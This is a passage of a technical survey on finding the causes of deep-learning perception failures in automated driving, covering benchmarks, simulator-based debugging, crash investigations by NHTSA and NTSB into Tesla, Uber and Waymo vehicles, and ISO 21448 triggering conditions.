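In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) contrast how people and networks analyse a difficult scene. People think of the lighting, the type and position of the objects, and the behaviour of other road users. A network learns correlations between pixel values and labels. It divides the space of possible images into regions, most of which have no meaning that anyone could put into words. The causes of its failures therefore need not match any condition a person would think of, and engineers can hardly identify in advance which rare situations will be critical for it.

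Some failures can't be traced to a physical cause in the image. For example, a network may get a picture right and then get it wrong when it is shifted by one pixel, even though any description of the scene fits both versions equally well.

If this argument counts against the optical checklist, it counts equally against the semantic hazards, such as unusual objects, that might be added to it. "Person using a wheelchair" and "low sun" are both descriptions in words, and either may group pictures that a network processes very differently.

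A network can fail in fog without having a concept of fog. Fog lowers contrast and washes out colours in similar ways across many pictures, so a network that is sensitive to these changes will fail on many of them. The word "fog" then predicts the failures, even if nothing inside the network corresponds to it.

Willers and colleagues accept that such descriptions are useful. They recommend using the optical checklist as a source of tests for known problems, and specifying training data by weather, road type and objects before searching the raw data for gaps. They write that problems nobody can predict turn up only "by chance", in randomly collected test drives.

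### What a count of failures can establish

Zendel and colleagues based WildDash on the premise that a network is weak against a hazard if it fails a significant number of tests containing that hazard. On this premise, the network should fail about as often on new pictures that have the same hazard label and were collected in the same way.

A higher failure rate under one hazard label does not establish what causes the failures. Suppose a network misses 20% of pedestrians in rain and 5% in dry weather. Half of the pedestrians in the rain carry umbrellas, and the network misses 35% of people under umbrellas and 5% of everyone else, whatever the weather. The label "rain" correctly predicts a higher miss rate, but better wipers would not prevent any of the misses, and the network would also miss people under parasols in sunshine.

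### Labelling what is unusual about each picture

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, tried to find out which properties of a picture go with errors. Trained annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures with three typical pictures of the same class. They ticked the differences on a list of 16 factors, including pose, background, lighting and texture, and described the main difference in their own words. The group then used a language program to match each description to one of the ticked factors, which became the picture's main factor. For each factor they calculated

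error ratio = error rate on pictures with this factor / error rate on all pictures

A vision transformer with 84% accuracy made errors 2.02 to 2.11 times as often as its overall rate on pictures with an unusual texture, an occluded object or an unusual subcategory. It misclassified about a third of these pictures, compared with 16% overall. Neither texture nor subcategory has much to do with light. A sheared sheep counts as an unusual texture, for example, and a minivan among cars as an unusual subcategory. The researchers studied 2,200 models and found similar weaknesses across different designs and training methods.

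We can learn little about optical hazards from these results, because ImageNet contains few badly lit photographs. Darkness was the main factor in only 123 pictures and brightness in 45. The paper lists darkness among the models' strengths in one comparison and among two models' weaknesses in another, an inconsistency that is unsurprising with so few examples.

The models' apparent robustness to pose doesn't contradict the experiments in which networks failed on overturned vehicles. Annotators ticked "pose" for about 80% of the pictures, since hardly any two photographs show an animal in the same position, so the factor mostly covers ordinary variation.

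The labels also have problems. Only one person annotated each picture, and some factors, such as subcategory and shape, tend to occur together. ImageNet's class labels are least accurate for the same factors on which the models do poorly, so some of the models' apparent errors may be mistakes in the dataset.

In a further experiment, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained a ResNet50 many times, varying only the random starting point and the strength of one type of alteration to the training pictures. Stronger colour changes reduced the error ratios for unusual colours and dark pictures, as expected, but they also reduced the ratio for large objects and increased the ratio for pose. Blurring the training pictures reduced the ratio for texture. A change to the training can therefore reduce errors that seem unrelated to it, which makes it harder to infer an error's cause from the change that reduces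 it. Part of the increase for pose may be arithmetic, however, because a factor's ratio rises when errors on other pictures fall faster than errors on pictures with that factor.

### Using a simulator to describe failures

In a photograph, an engineer can only note which conditions happen to occur together. A simulator lets the engineer set them. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, used this advantage to explain the failures of networks that monitor a driver's face. Two of the networks estimated the direction of the head, and one located points such as the corners of the eyes. Their method, SEDE, works as follows:

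1. It collects real photographs on which the network failed and groups them by how much each part of the network contributed to the output.
2. For each group, it varies the simulator's settings until it has produced similar pictures that also cause failures.
3. It looks for pictures with nearly the same settings that the network gets right.
4. A program compares the two sets and derives rules, such as a range of head angles, that separate them.

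One rule might be that the network fails when the head turns more than 60 degrees and the light comes from an angle above 45 degrees, which leaves both eyes barely visible and in shadow. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, calls this a triggering condition.

The method produced rules for 26 of 31 groups. The researchers tested each rule on 500 new pictures that matched it, and for 25 of the rules the network was significantly less accurate than on random simulator pictures. One head-direction network was right on 87.0% of the random pictures but on only 6.2% to 79.8% of those that matched a rule. In 20 of the 26 groups, at least a quarter of the settings varied much less than in random pictures. The researchers conclude from this that failures usually require a particular combination of conditions.

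This partly answers the sceptics. The groups came from the network's internal calculations, not from a list of likely causes, yet most could be described in terms of angles and light. But the method can only find causes included in the simulator's settings, which are themselves a list. The simulators had only 13 and 23 settings, and a street can vary in far more ways than a face in a car. For one group, the simulator produced no failing pictures, possibly because the real cause was jewellery, which it could not draw.

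Retraining on pictures that matched the rules raised the three networks' accuracy on real photographs by 4.5, 6.1 and 18.7 percentage points. Retraining on the same number of random simulator pictures improved only one network, by 4.5 points, and made the other two worse. The gains may be smaller in practice, because the head-direction tests used photographs of a single person and the researchers kept whichever of three retrained networks scored best on the test pictures.

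### What people can still recognise

Hu and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and measured how far an image can deteriorate before people stop recognising what it shows. Their requirement that a system should cope with whatever people can still see needs a limit for each kind of change. They measured the visible change on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means no visible loss of quality:

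visible change = 1 − visual information fidelity

*Visual information fidelity* is a standard measure of how much of the original image's information remains. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. Their accuracy stayed steady up to a visible change of 0.84 for frost and 0.98 for defocus blur, but only up to 0.48 for random colour changes.

Within these limits, the researchers require a network to be at least as accurate on the altered pictures as on the originals. They also require its answers to stay the same, which testers can check without knowing the right answers.

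None of the 13 tested networks met the requirements with 95% confidence, but they performed better than this result suggests. The check requires strong evidence that a network has lost no accuracy, so even a network that was exactly as accurate on altered pictures as on originals would fail about 19 times out of 20. ResNet50's accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 99.1% when the researchers added noise. The largest loss was 8 percentage points, for a network tested on tiny pictures with altered contrast.

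The limits are more useful than the pass rate for tracing causes. If a network fails on a picture that people still recognise, the picture contains enough information for the task, so lost information cannot fully explain the failure. If people fail too, it is less certain that the information was lost, because a network might use differences too faint for people to notice in a fifth of a second.

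### Asking language models to suggest causes

Vision-language models can search for possible causes on a larger scale than people can. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, describe a system from Apple that explains the errors of object detectors. A language model suggests conditions that might make the task difficult, such as "bicycle lying on the ground" or "bicycle at night". The system adds conditions that it finds in descriptions of the actual test pictures. A vision-language model then answers, for every object, whether the condition applies. Its scores for the words "yes" and "no" give a number between 0 and 1:

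match = exp(*z*(yes)) / (exp(*z*(yes)) + exp(*z*(no)))

The system keeps a condition only if errors become more frequent as the match gets stronger. Zhang and colleagues add this check because a group may have a high error rate without a systematic weakness, either because it contains many objects that do not belong in it or because the model reported a condition that is not there.

On the group's own benchmark for object detection, the precision of the system's top ten results was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. But the benchmark cannot show whether the system finds causes that people would miss. Three experts examined the detectors' errors and defined the conditions to be found, including 21 for detection. The group then replaced all errors outside these conditions with correct answers, which removed the kind of failure that Willers and colleagues worry about.

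Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, checked what happens when automatic labels are wrong. They used CLIP to label 202,599 celebrity portraits by attributes such as age, gender and headwear, and searched for groups in which a vision transformer failed to report a person. The portraits also had human labels, so the researchers could compare the results.

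According to the human labels, the worst group was women wearing hats, with an error rate of 69%. With CLIP's labels, the group's error rate appeared to be only 38%. CLIP had put 7,393 pictures in this group, while people had put only 2,947 there, so at least 60% of CLIP's choices were wrong. If *P* is the share of correctly labelled pictures in a group, then

observed error = *P* × error on correctly labelled pictures + (1 − *P*) × error on the others

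The wrongly labelled pictures were easier for the network, so they made the weakness look smaller than it was. Wrong labels also created a false weakness. According to CLIP's labels, the worst group was people with hats and pale skin, but CLIP is poor at recognising pale skin. The researchers had people check 60 pictures per attribute and used the results to correct the error rates. The correction raised the estimate for women in hats to 61%, and the pale-skin group no longer appeared as a weakness.

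Their correction assumes that the tested network's errors are independent of CLIP's, but they found this is not always true. Earlier work they cite found CLIP less reliable on pedestrians in poor light, in complex poses or behind other objects. These conditions are also hard for the tested networks, so automatic labels may be least reliable for the failures that matter most.

Gannamaneni and colleagues' method finds weaknesses only along dimensions that experts list beforehand. Three other methods need no such list because they group pictures by similarities in a network's internal data. Each method's top group overlapped little with the five worst groups in the human labels, with overlap scores of at most 0.32 on a scale where 1 means identical. One of these top groups contained 64% of all the missed people, but its description was too general to act on. These methods may find weaknesses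 that nobody has thought of, but engineers then have to work out what the pictures in a group have in common.

### Four tests of cause

An engineer can learn more about a single failure by changing one thing at a time than by searching for patterns. The table lists four tests.

| Question | How to test it | What "yes" suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read the frame? | Show people the same frame without the rest of the video | The image contains enough information | People may guess from the surroundings |
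| Does restoring the light fix the error? | Photograph the same scene without the glare or fog | The optical condition contributes to the error | The light may have been unfamiliar, with no important detail lost |
| Does retraining fix it? | Add similar pictures, then test on new ones | The network had more to learn | Any extra training might have helped |
| Does swapping the object under the same light fix it? | Put a familiar object in the same place | The object's appearance contributes to the error | The new object may stand out better from the background |

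The two imagined frames from the start would give opposite results. Nobody can find the man in the low sun, and another pedestrian in the same place would disappear too. Shading the camera reveals him, but retraining does not help. Everyone can see the woman tying her shoe, and the network recognises a standing woman in the same place. Changing the light makes no difference, but retraining on crouching people helps.

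For the lighting test, engineers have to change the light in the scene itself, because brightening or darkening the image file cannot bring back lost detail. The retraining test needs a comparison network trained for just as long on ordinary pictures, which the WildDash 2 experiment lacked. For the object test, both objects should be similar in size, colour and brightness.

Suppose a network misses a tank truck in fog. People can still recognise the truck, and the network detects it once the fog clears. The network also detects an ordinary truck in the same fog, and retraining on tank trucks in fog fixes the error. The answer to every question is "yes", so both the fog and the type of truck contribute to the failure.

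### When two causes work together

The invented table below gives the percentage of trucks that a network misses in each combination of weather and truck.

| | Familiar truck | Unfamiliar truck |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1% | 5% |
| Fog | 4% | 40% |

Fog alone adds 3 percentage points to the miss rate, and an unfamiliar truck alone adds 4. If the effects simply added up, the network would miss 8% of unfamiliar trucks in fog. If they multiplied, it would miss 20%, because fog makes misses four times as frequent and unfamiliarity five times. The actual figure is 40%, so each condition makes the other's effect worse, which statisticians call an *interaction*.

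A network may plausibly fail to recognise an unfamiliar truck in fog because the truck has neither a familiar outline nor visible details. The network may still recognise a familiar truck in fog by its outline, or an unfamiliar one in clear air by details such as wheels and lights.

Fog's share of the problem depends on how it is calculated. The miss rate is 40% for unfamiliar trucks in fog, 39 points higher than for familiar trucks in clear air. Clearing the fog would reduce the rate for unfamiliar trucks to 5%, which removes 35 of the 39 points, or 90%. But adding fog to familiar trucks in clear air raises their rate by only 3 points, or 8% of the 39. Both calculations are correct. By the first method, unfamiliarity accounts for 92% of the increase, so the two shares add up to 182%. Averaging the two methods gives fog 49% and unfamiliarity 51%, but this split is a convention and does not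 predict what any particular repair would achieve.

The answer for a whole fleet also depends on where it drives. Suppose 5% of trucks are unfamiliar and fog affects 10% of encounters, independently of truck type. Out of 10,000 trucks, the network misses 166. Without fog it would miss 120, so removing fog would prevent 28% of the misses. In a region where fog affects 40% of encounters, the same network misses 304 trucks, and removing fog would prevent 61% of those misses.

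It is more useful to ask how many misses a particular change would prevent on particular roads, because that has a definite answer that a company can compare with the cost of the change. WildDash's impact scores cannot provide this answer when hazards interact, because they treat one hazard at a time. Testers need results for familiar and unfamiliar trucks, each with and without fog. Even 50 frames of unfamiliar trucks in fog would reveal the interaction, since the network would miss about 20 of them, compared with the 4 expected if the effects added up.

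The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* does little to prompt a test of an unusual truck in fog, because each row combines one guideword with one parameter, and fog and unusual trucks appear in separate rows. Row 12, on light sources arranged in a regular pattern, notes that the hazards depend on the "combined" parameters but names no combinations. Testing every pair of the 1,470 rows is impractical, as there are more than a million pairs. A team could instead pair each of the nine WildDash clusters other than "variations" with each of a dozen unusual vehicles, which gives 108 combinations to photograph or simulate.

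## Driving incidents sorted by optical and learned cause

An engineer with a simulator can remove fog or replace one truck with another and see which change prevents the error. After a real crash, investigators have only logs, video and witnesses. In the United States, two agencies do most of this work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and looks for defects that can lead to a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of accidents and recommends changes, but does not assign fault.

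Neither agency sorts crashes into optical and learned causes, so we have to infer the cause from the evidence they publish. Some crashes fit neither label because the software perceived the object but misjudged what it would do or how much it mattered.

### Glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Tesla driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. It uses only cameras to perceive the road ahead. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after four reports of crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 the agency had counted nine such crashes, one of them fatal.

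NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes collisions in which glare or airborne particles impaired the cameras, and FSD either did not detect the problem or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In some of these collisions, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These are the clearest optical cases on record, and the checklist's rows on strong light and airborne particles cover them well. But poor training may have contributed, as it apparently did to the WildDash 2 network's losses from overexposure. NHTSA has not published a comparison of FSD on the same roads with and without glare.

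The alleged defect is the missing warning, not the missed vehicle. When Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in 2021, it introduced software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras. A frame full of glare may contain too little information to locate a car, but it still contains enough to detect the glare. So if the software misses the glare, the cause may be learned, even though the cause of the missed vehicle is optical.

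NHTSA is pursuing this possibility. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, the agency asks Tesla how many images in the monitor's training and test data show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks for the monitor's counts of correct and false alarms and the threshold at which it reacts. A monitor trained on many images of fog could still warn too late if its threshold were too high, and more training images would not correct that.

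Tesla started developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In April 2025 the company announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Using camera data from an earlier stage could plausibly recover detail that later processing discards, but not detail lost to overexposure.

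A second NHTSA document with the same title opens an engineering analysis, EA26002, as the next phase of the investigation. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and adds six recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated monitors. In July, the agency was still collecting evidence, and Tesla's answers were due by 12 August.

NHTSA selected the nine crashes for their poor visibility, so they can't show how much more dangerous FSD is in glare or fog. Calculating a crash rate would require the distance that cars drove with FSD in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, so the true number could be higher.

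### A white trailer and a bright sky

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a semitrailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. Autopilot, an earlier Tesla driver-assistance system, was controlling the car's speed and steering. Neither the driver nor the car braked, and the driver died. Tesla said the system had failed to detect the white trailer against a "brightly lit sky".

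Tesla's explanation is optical. If a white surface and the sky behind it produce almost the same values in the camera, there is no visible edge between them. The lower part of the trailer and its wheels might still stand out, but the large white side would be hard to find.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the weather was clear and the sun was high and behind the car. A witness said that sun glare was not a problem. The sun therefore did not blind the camera, but Tesla's explanation could still be right, because a white trailer in sunlight can be about as bright as the sky.

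NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) gives a different reason for the missing brake response. The camera system classified targets using a large dataset of images of the *rear* of vehicles. The side of a trailer would not have counted as a "true" target in that dataset. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, but the trailer was moving across the car's path. Automatic braking required both sensors to agree.

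The gap in the training images is a learned cause, but it followed here from a decision about what the system should do. NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers and several suppliers, and none said that its automatic braking systems up to the 2016 model year were designed to brake for crossing traffic. The NTSB concluded that Tesla's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

NHTSA also ran a test similar to swapping the object, driving a Model S and a Mercedes towards a realistic artificial vehicle that crossed their path. Neither car responded effectively, though both avoided a collision in most tests where they approached a vehicle from behind. The system could evidently fail to handle crossing vehicles even without that particular white trailer and sky.

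The two agencies therefore attribute the missing response to the system's design rather than the sky, but they do not establish that the sky made no difference. Engineers could have tested this by placing a dark trailer across the road under the same sky, then the rear of a white trailer in the same position. If the system had missed the dark side but detected the white rear, the sky would hardly have mattered.

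The cruise control could also brake for an unclassified object in the car's path, but only if both the camera and radar detected it. The recorded data contained no sign that the system had detected any vehicle or object at the time of the crash.

The checklist's entry on surfaces without texture would apply to the white side of the trailer. Row 346, on unusual orientations, is less likely to have led a tester to consider the side view, because drivers see trucks from the side at every junction. The view was unusual only compared with the dataset, so a tester would have had to know what the dataset contained to recognise it as unusual.

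On 1 March 2019, another Tesla drove under the side of a semitrailer and lost its roof, this time in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that the car struck the trailer just behind its midpoint while the truck was moving at about 18 km/h. The similarity to the Williston crash suggests that crossing trailers were still a hazard nearly three years later, but it does not prove that the same perception error caused both crashes.

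### A woman with a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an experimental system that did all the driving on mapped routes. An operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary, but was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019).

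Darkness explains little of this crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes a dry road with street lighting. The car had radar and LiDAR, which both work in the dark. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and LiDAR detected her 5.2 seconds before it. The system reported no sensor failure during the trip.

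The table shows how the system interpreted her, based on the timeline that the NTSB reconstructed from its records. "Other" was the class for unknown objects.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
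| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The software normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would usually continue along that lane. The changing labels were dangerous because the software stopped using the earlier positions whenever the label changed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the same rule.

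To calculate an object's velocity, software needs at least two of its positions and the time between them. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 5.6 metres in four seconds, more than the width of a lane, and a program that keeps her positions can easily detect that she is crossing. A program that discards them whenever it relabels her has to start again. Uber's software kept detecting Herzberg in new places but repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the road.

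The system had enough time to stop the car. It could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within these limits, a car travelling at about 71 km/h needs roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at constant speed. Radar had detected Herzberg 3.5 seconds before the car needed to start braking. By the time the software predicted that she would be directly in the car's path, she was only about 22 metres away.

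The software then suppressed braking for one second, while the car travelled another 19 metres. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software was designed to apply its maximum braking only if that would prevent a collision completely. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before the impact.

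The crash had at least three causes inside the software: unstable classification, a rule that discarded useful history, and a rule that delayed braking. Only the unstable classification could have come from a learned component, and the NTSB's timeline does not show why it occurred. A plausible reason is that a person pushing a bicycle resembles both a pedestrian and a cyclist, but the software also alternated between "vehicle" and "other", and it never classified the victim as a pedestrian in the timeline.

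IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB's final report describes a slightly different limit. The system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it might still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. In both accounts, the system treated people differently depending on their location. Networks can learn this dependence from training pictures, but engineers can also write it into the rules.

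The checklist's rows on objects in unusual or "forbidden" places, such as a person crossing away from a crosswalk, would have been useful here. Testing such a case with a pedestrian pushing a bicycle could have exposed the failure before the crash. The checklist's algorithm rows also cover stored history, and a later set of guidewords includes "intermittent", a more direct prompt for an output that comes and goes. The optical rows would not have helped much.

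Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the label changed and could brake hard to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision. The company told the NTSB that the revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started to brake more than four seconds before the impact. Because Uber changed several things at once, this result does not show how much each change would have helped.

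The case also shows that a class for unknown objects is not enough. Unlike networks with closed label sets, Uber's software could label an object "other", but it treated every such object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

### Poles, hoses and power lines

In 2024 Waymo recalled the software of its driverless cars after one hit a utility pole in Phoenix. The company said the software had assigned the pole a low damage score. If so, the car had detected the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it, so a cleaner lens or better object recognition might not have prevented the collision.

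A second Waymo recall, in 2025, followed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. These collisions are harder to sort by cause. A chain across a driveway is thin enough to cover only a few pixels in a distant image, which would be an optical limit. But the software might instead have detected the chain and classified it as something the car could drive through.

*Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) mentions several other incidents in which automated vehicles hit unusual debris, continued over downed power lines or drove over a pressurised water hose that emergency responders had laid out. These objects are good examples of the long tail, and row 552, on unexpected objects, is relevant to all of them. But a brief description of an incident is not enough to identify its cause. A cable 2 centimetres thick would be about two pixels wide at 20 metres with the camera that Pinggera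 and colleagues used in their work on lost cargo. A car that drove over such a cable might have failed to resolve it, mistaken it for a crack in the road, or recognised it without treating it as dangerous.

Engineers would need to know what the software recorded in each case. If the cable was missing from the software's list of objects, they could check whether it was visible in the camera images. If it was listed with the wrong label, they could look for similar cables in the training data. If the label was right, they would have to examine the rules for planning the car's path.

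Companies with large fleets have an advantage in finding such cases. In its July letter, NHTSA quotes a Tesla post stating that the company's global fleet drives half a million miles every three and a half minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to strange situations "no matter how rare". At that rate, the fleet covers about 206 million miles a day. It would encounter a surprise that occurs once in 100 billion miles, as in Koopman's imaginary world with many kinds of surprise, about once every 16 months.

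A fleet can learn from an encounter only if somebody notices it, saves the data and labels it correctly. Tesla has had difficulty identifying its own crashes in poor visibility, which suggests that this is not easy even when the event is a collision. If a car drives over a hose without damage, nothing in the log may mark the event as unusual.

### False alarms and the misses they cause

A false alarm can also have a learned cause. In 2021 a Tesla driver published a video in which the car's display repeatedly showed the low, yellow moon as an amber traffic light. A person could easily recognise the moon, so missing information is an unlikely explanation. A yellow disc above the road has the colour and position of an amber light, and the software may have relied too heavily on these cues.

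Phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there, can cause a rear-end collision. Engineers usually try to prevent it by requiring stronger evidence before the car brakes, but this makes the car more likely to miss real obstacles.

Suppose a program decides once a second whether to brake hard, and brakes needlessly once in every 100,000 decisions. The car will make one needless emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving. A stricter threshold might reduce this to one every 278 hours but raise the share of real obstacles the program misses from 1% to 3%. The images and the network have not changed, so the additional misses come from the threshold.

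This trade-off was part of the background to the crashes in Williston and Tempe. NHTSA notes that carmakers designed the object classification in their emergency braking systems to avoid needless braking. Research it sponsored had already found in 2011 that designers would have difficulty making the systems handle crossing collisions without risking more false activations. Uber's one-second delay was also meant to avoid needless braking.

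In its FSD investigation, NHTSA asks Tesla to list every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, along with any effect on missed detections. It also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Detecting fog correctly does little good if the driver does not notice the alert.

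The checklist's rows on false detections do not prompt an engineer to check whether fixing one kind of error has increased another. Testers can check for this by rerunning all the obstacle tests after every change to a threshold.

### Crashes that outsiders cannot sort

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the reports.

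The software could have made a perception error and stopped for an obstacle that did not exist, or it could have detected poor visibility and stopped as a precaution. The car could also have had a mechanical fault, or the driver could have stopped responding. The NTSB's Williston report explains that the 2016 version of Autopilot would stop the car in its lane if the driver ignored every warning to hold the wheel. Current software may behave differently, but the example shows that a stationary car is not necessarily evidence of faulty vision.

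*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reports on further US crashes in which federal records list one of the two systems as engaged. Redactions again limit what the public can learn. "Engaged" means only that the system was on, and another driver can still hit a car that has a perfect view of the road.

### Why counts by cause would mislead

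A count of crashes by perception cause would show how much of the danger the optical checklist covers, but the crash records described here are a poor basis for one. They were written to find defects, assign a probable cause or meet a reporting duty, and perception is only part of each task. In the Williston case, the NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause, with the design of Autopilot contributing to the inattention. A count based only on probable causes would record no vision failure in that crash.

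Optical causes are also easier to document. A police officer can record fog, low sun or a wet road at the scene, but the evidence that a training set contained too few trailer sides is in the company's files. That information became public after Williston because NHTSA asked how the camera system worked. If analysts sorted a large set of ordinary crash reports, they would probably identify many optical causes and some learned ones, and leave a large group of unknowns that included many more learned ones.

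The choice of sensors complicates the sorting further. Glare disturbs a camera but hardly affects radar, so a crash that glare causes in a car with only cameras might not happen in one that also has radar. The cause of such a crash could be described as glare, the lack of radar, or both. NHTSA has asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a vision-only system. But extra sensors do not prevent every error. The car in Williston had radar, and the one in Tempe had radar and LiDAR.

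In one question to Tesla, NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system can *detect* an object, and separately the greatest distance at which it can *classify* one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The answers would help to separate sensing from interpretation. If fog shortened both distances equally, lost information would be a likely explanation. If the system could still detect distant objects but not classify them, engineers would have to find out whether missing detail or training was responsible. Tesla may ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential.

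A useful public record would state, for each crash, whether the object was visible in the sensor data, whether the software detected it, how the software classified it, what path the software predicted and how the car responded. The NTSB's report on Tempe comes closest. The records of most other cases lack at least one of these facts. None of the investigations described here ran all four tests of cause, so even the best-supported assignments in the table are tentative.

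| Case | Most likely assignment | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD in glare, fog and dust: missed vehicles | Optical, perhaps partly learned | Fairly high | Poor visibility in all nine crashes, but no comparison in clear conditions |
| Tesla FSD in glare, fog and dust: late or missing warnings | Learned, threshold or both | Low | The frames probably showed the poor visibility, but the monitor's training data are not public |
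| Williston, 2016 | Learned, following from a limited design | Moderate | Trailer sides were not targets, but nobody tested the effect of the sky |
| Tempe, 2018 | Not optical; partly learned and partly a matter of prediction and braking rules | High for "not optical", moderate for the rest | Detection more than five seconds before impact, followed by changing labels and lost history |
| Waymo and the utility pole, 2024 | Not perception | Moderate | The software scored the pole but underestimated the damage |
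| Waymo and chains or gates, 2025 | Unknown | – | The barriers may have been unseen or misjudged |
| Moon shown as an amber light, 2021 | Learned | Moderate | The moon was easy to recognise, but the evidence is one driver's video |
| Teslas stationary in traffic lanes, reported 2026 | Unknown | – | Tesla redacted the reasons |

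## Triggering conditions in ISO 21448 and the taxonomies built around them

ISO 21448 (2022) gives carmakers a vocabulary for tracing how a possible weakness could lead to an accident. It covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF, meaning the risk from a system that works as designed but not well enough. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken wire. The Uber car in Tempe reported no sensor failure, so its errors would fall under SOTIF.

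### From a weakness to a hazard

ISO 21448 describes how a hazard develops in four steps:

1. A component has a *functional insufficiency*, a weakness in its specification or performance.
2. A *triggering condition* in the driving situation exposes the weakness.
3. The component produces a wrong output.
4. The wrong output may lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that reads road signs from camera images but has never seen a certain sign that orders drivers to stop, or any sign like it. The gap in its training does no harm until the car meets this sign, when the network fails to recognise it and the car drives on. If the network mistakes the sign for another that also means "stop", the car stops anyway, so the wrong output causes no hazard.

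Fog and a costume can both start such a chain, as these imagined cases show.

| | Fog | Costume |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The camera cannot separate a person from the background at low contrast | The network has learned to recognise people only in ordinary clothes |
| Triggering condition | Fog lies on the road | A pedestrian wears a costume that hides the arms and legs |
| Wrong output | No pedestrian detected | No pedestrian detected |
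| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake | The car does not brake |

SOTIF can therefore cover both optical and learned causes. It also requires more from an analyst than the optical checklist, which files each hazard at the place where it first occurred. An analyst who lists fog under SOTIF must also state whether the camera, the network or both cannot handle it, which makes a gap in the training data harder to overlook.

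Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers try to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. They must also show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and watch for new risks once the cars are on the road. A hazard list helps by turning unknown scenarios into known ones. Newer guideword schemes such as GOBI can supply further triggering conditions.

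Explanations of SOTIF often use optical examples. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection*, illustrate it with a car that misses a pedestrian in the glare of oncoming traffic, and Patel and colleagues mention adverse weather. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, point out that ISO 21448 does not explicitly mention deep neural networks, although they say it covers some of the networks' weaknesses. An engineer can easily enter a costume as a triggering condition, but only after thinking of that possibility.

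### Starting from how sensors work

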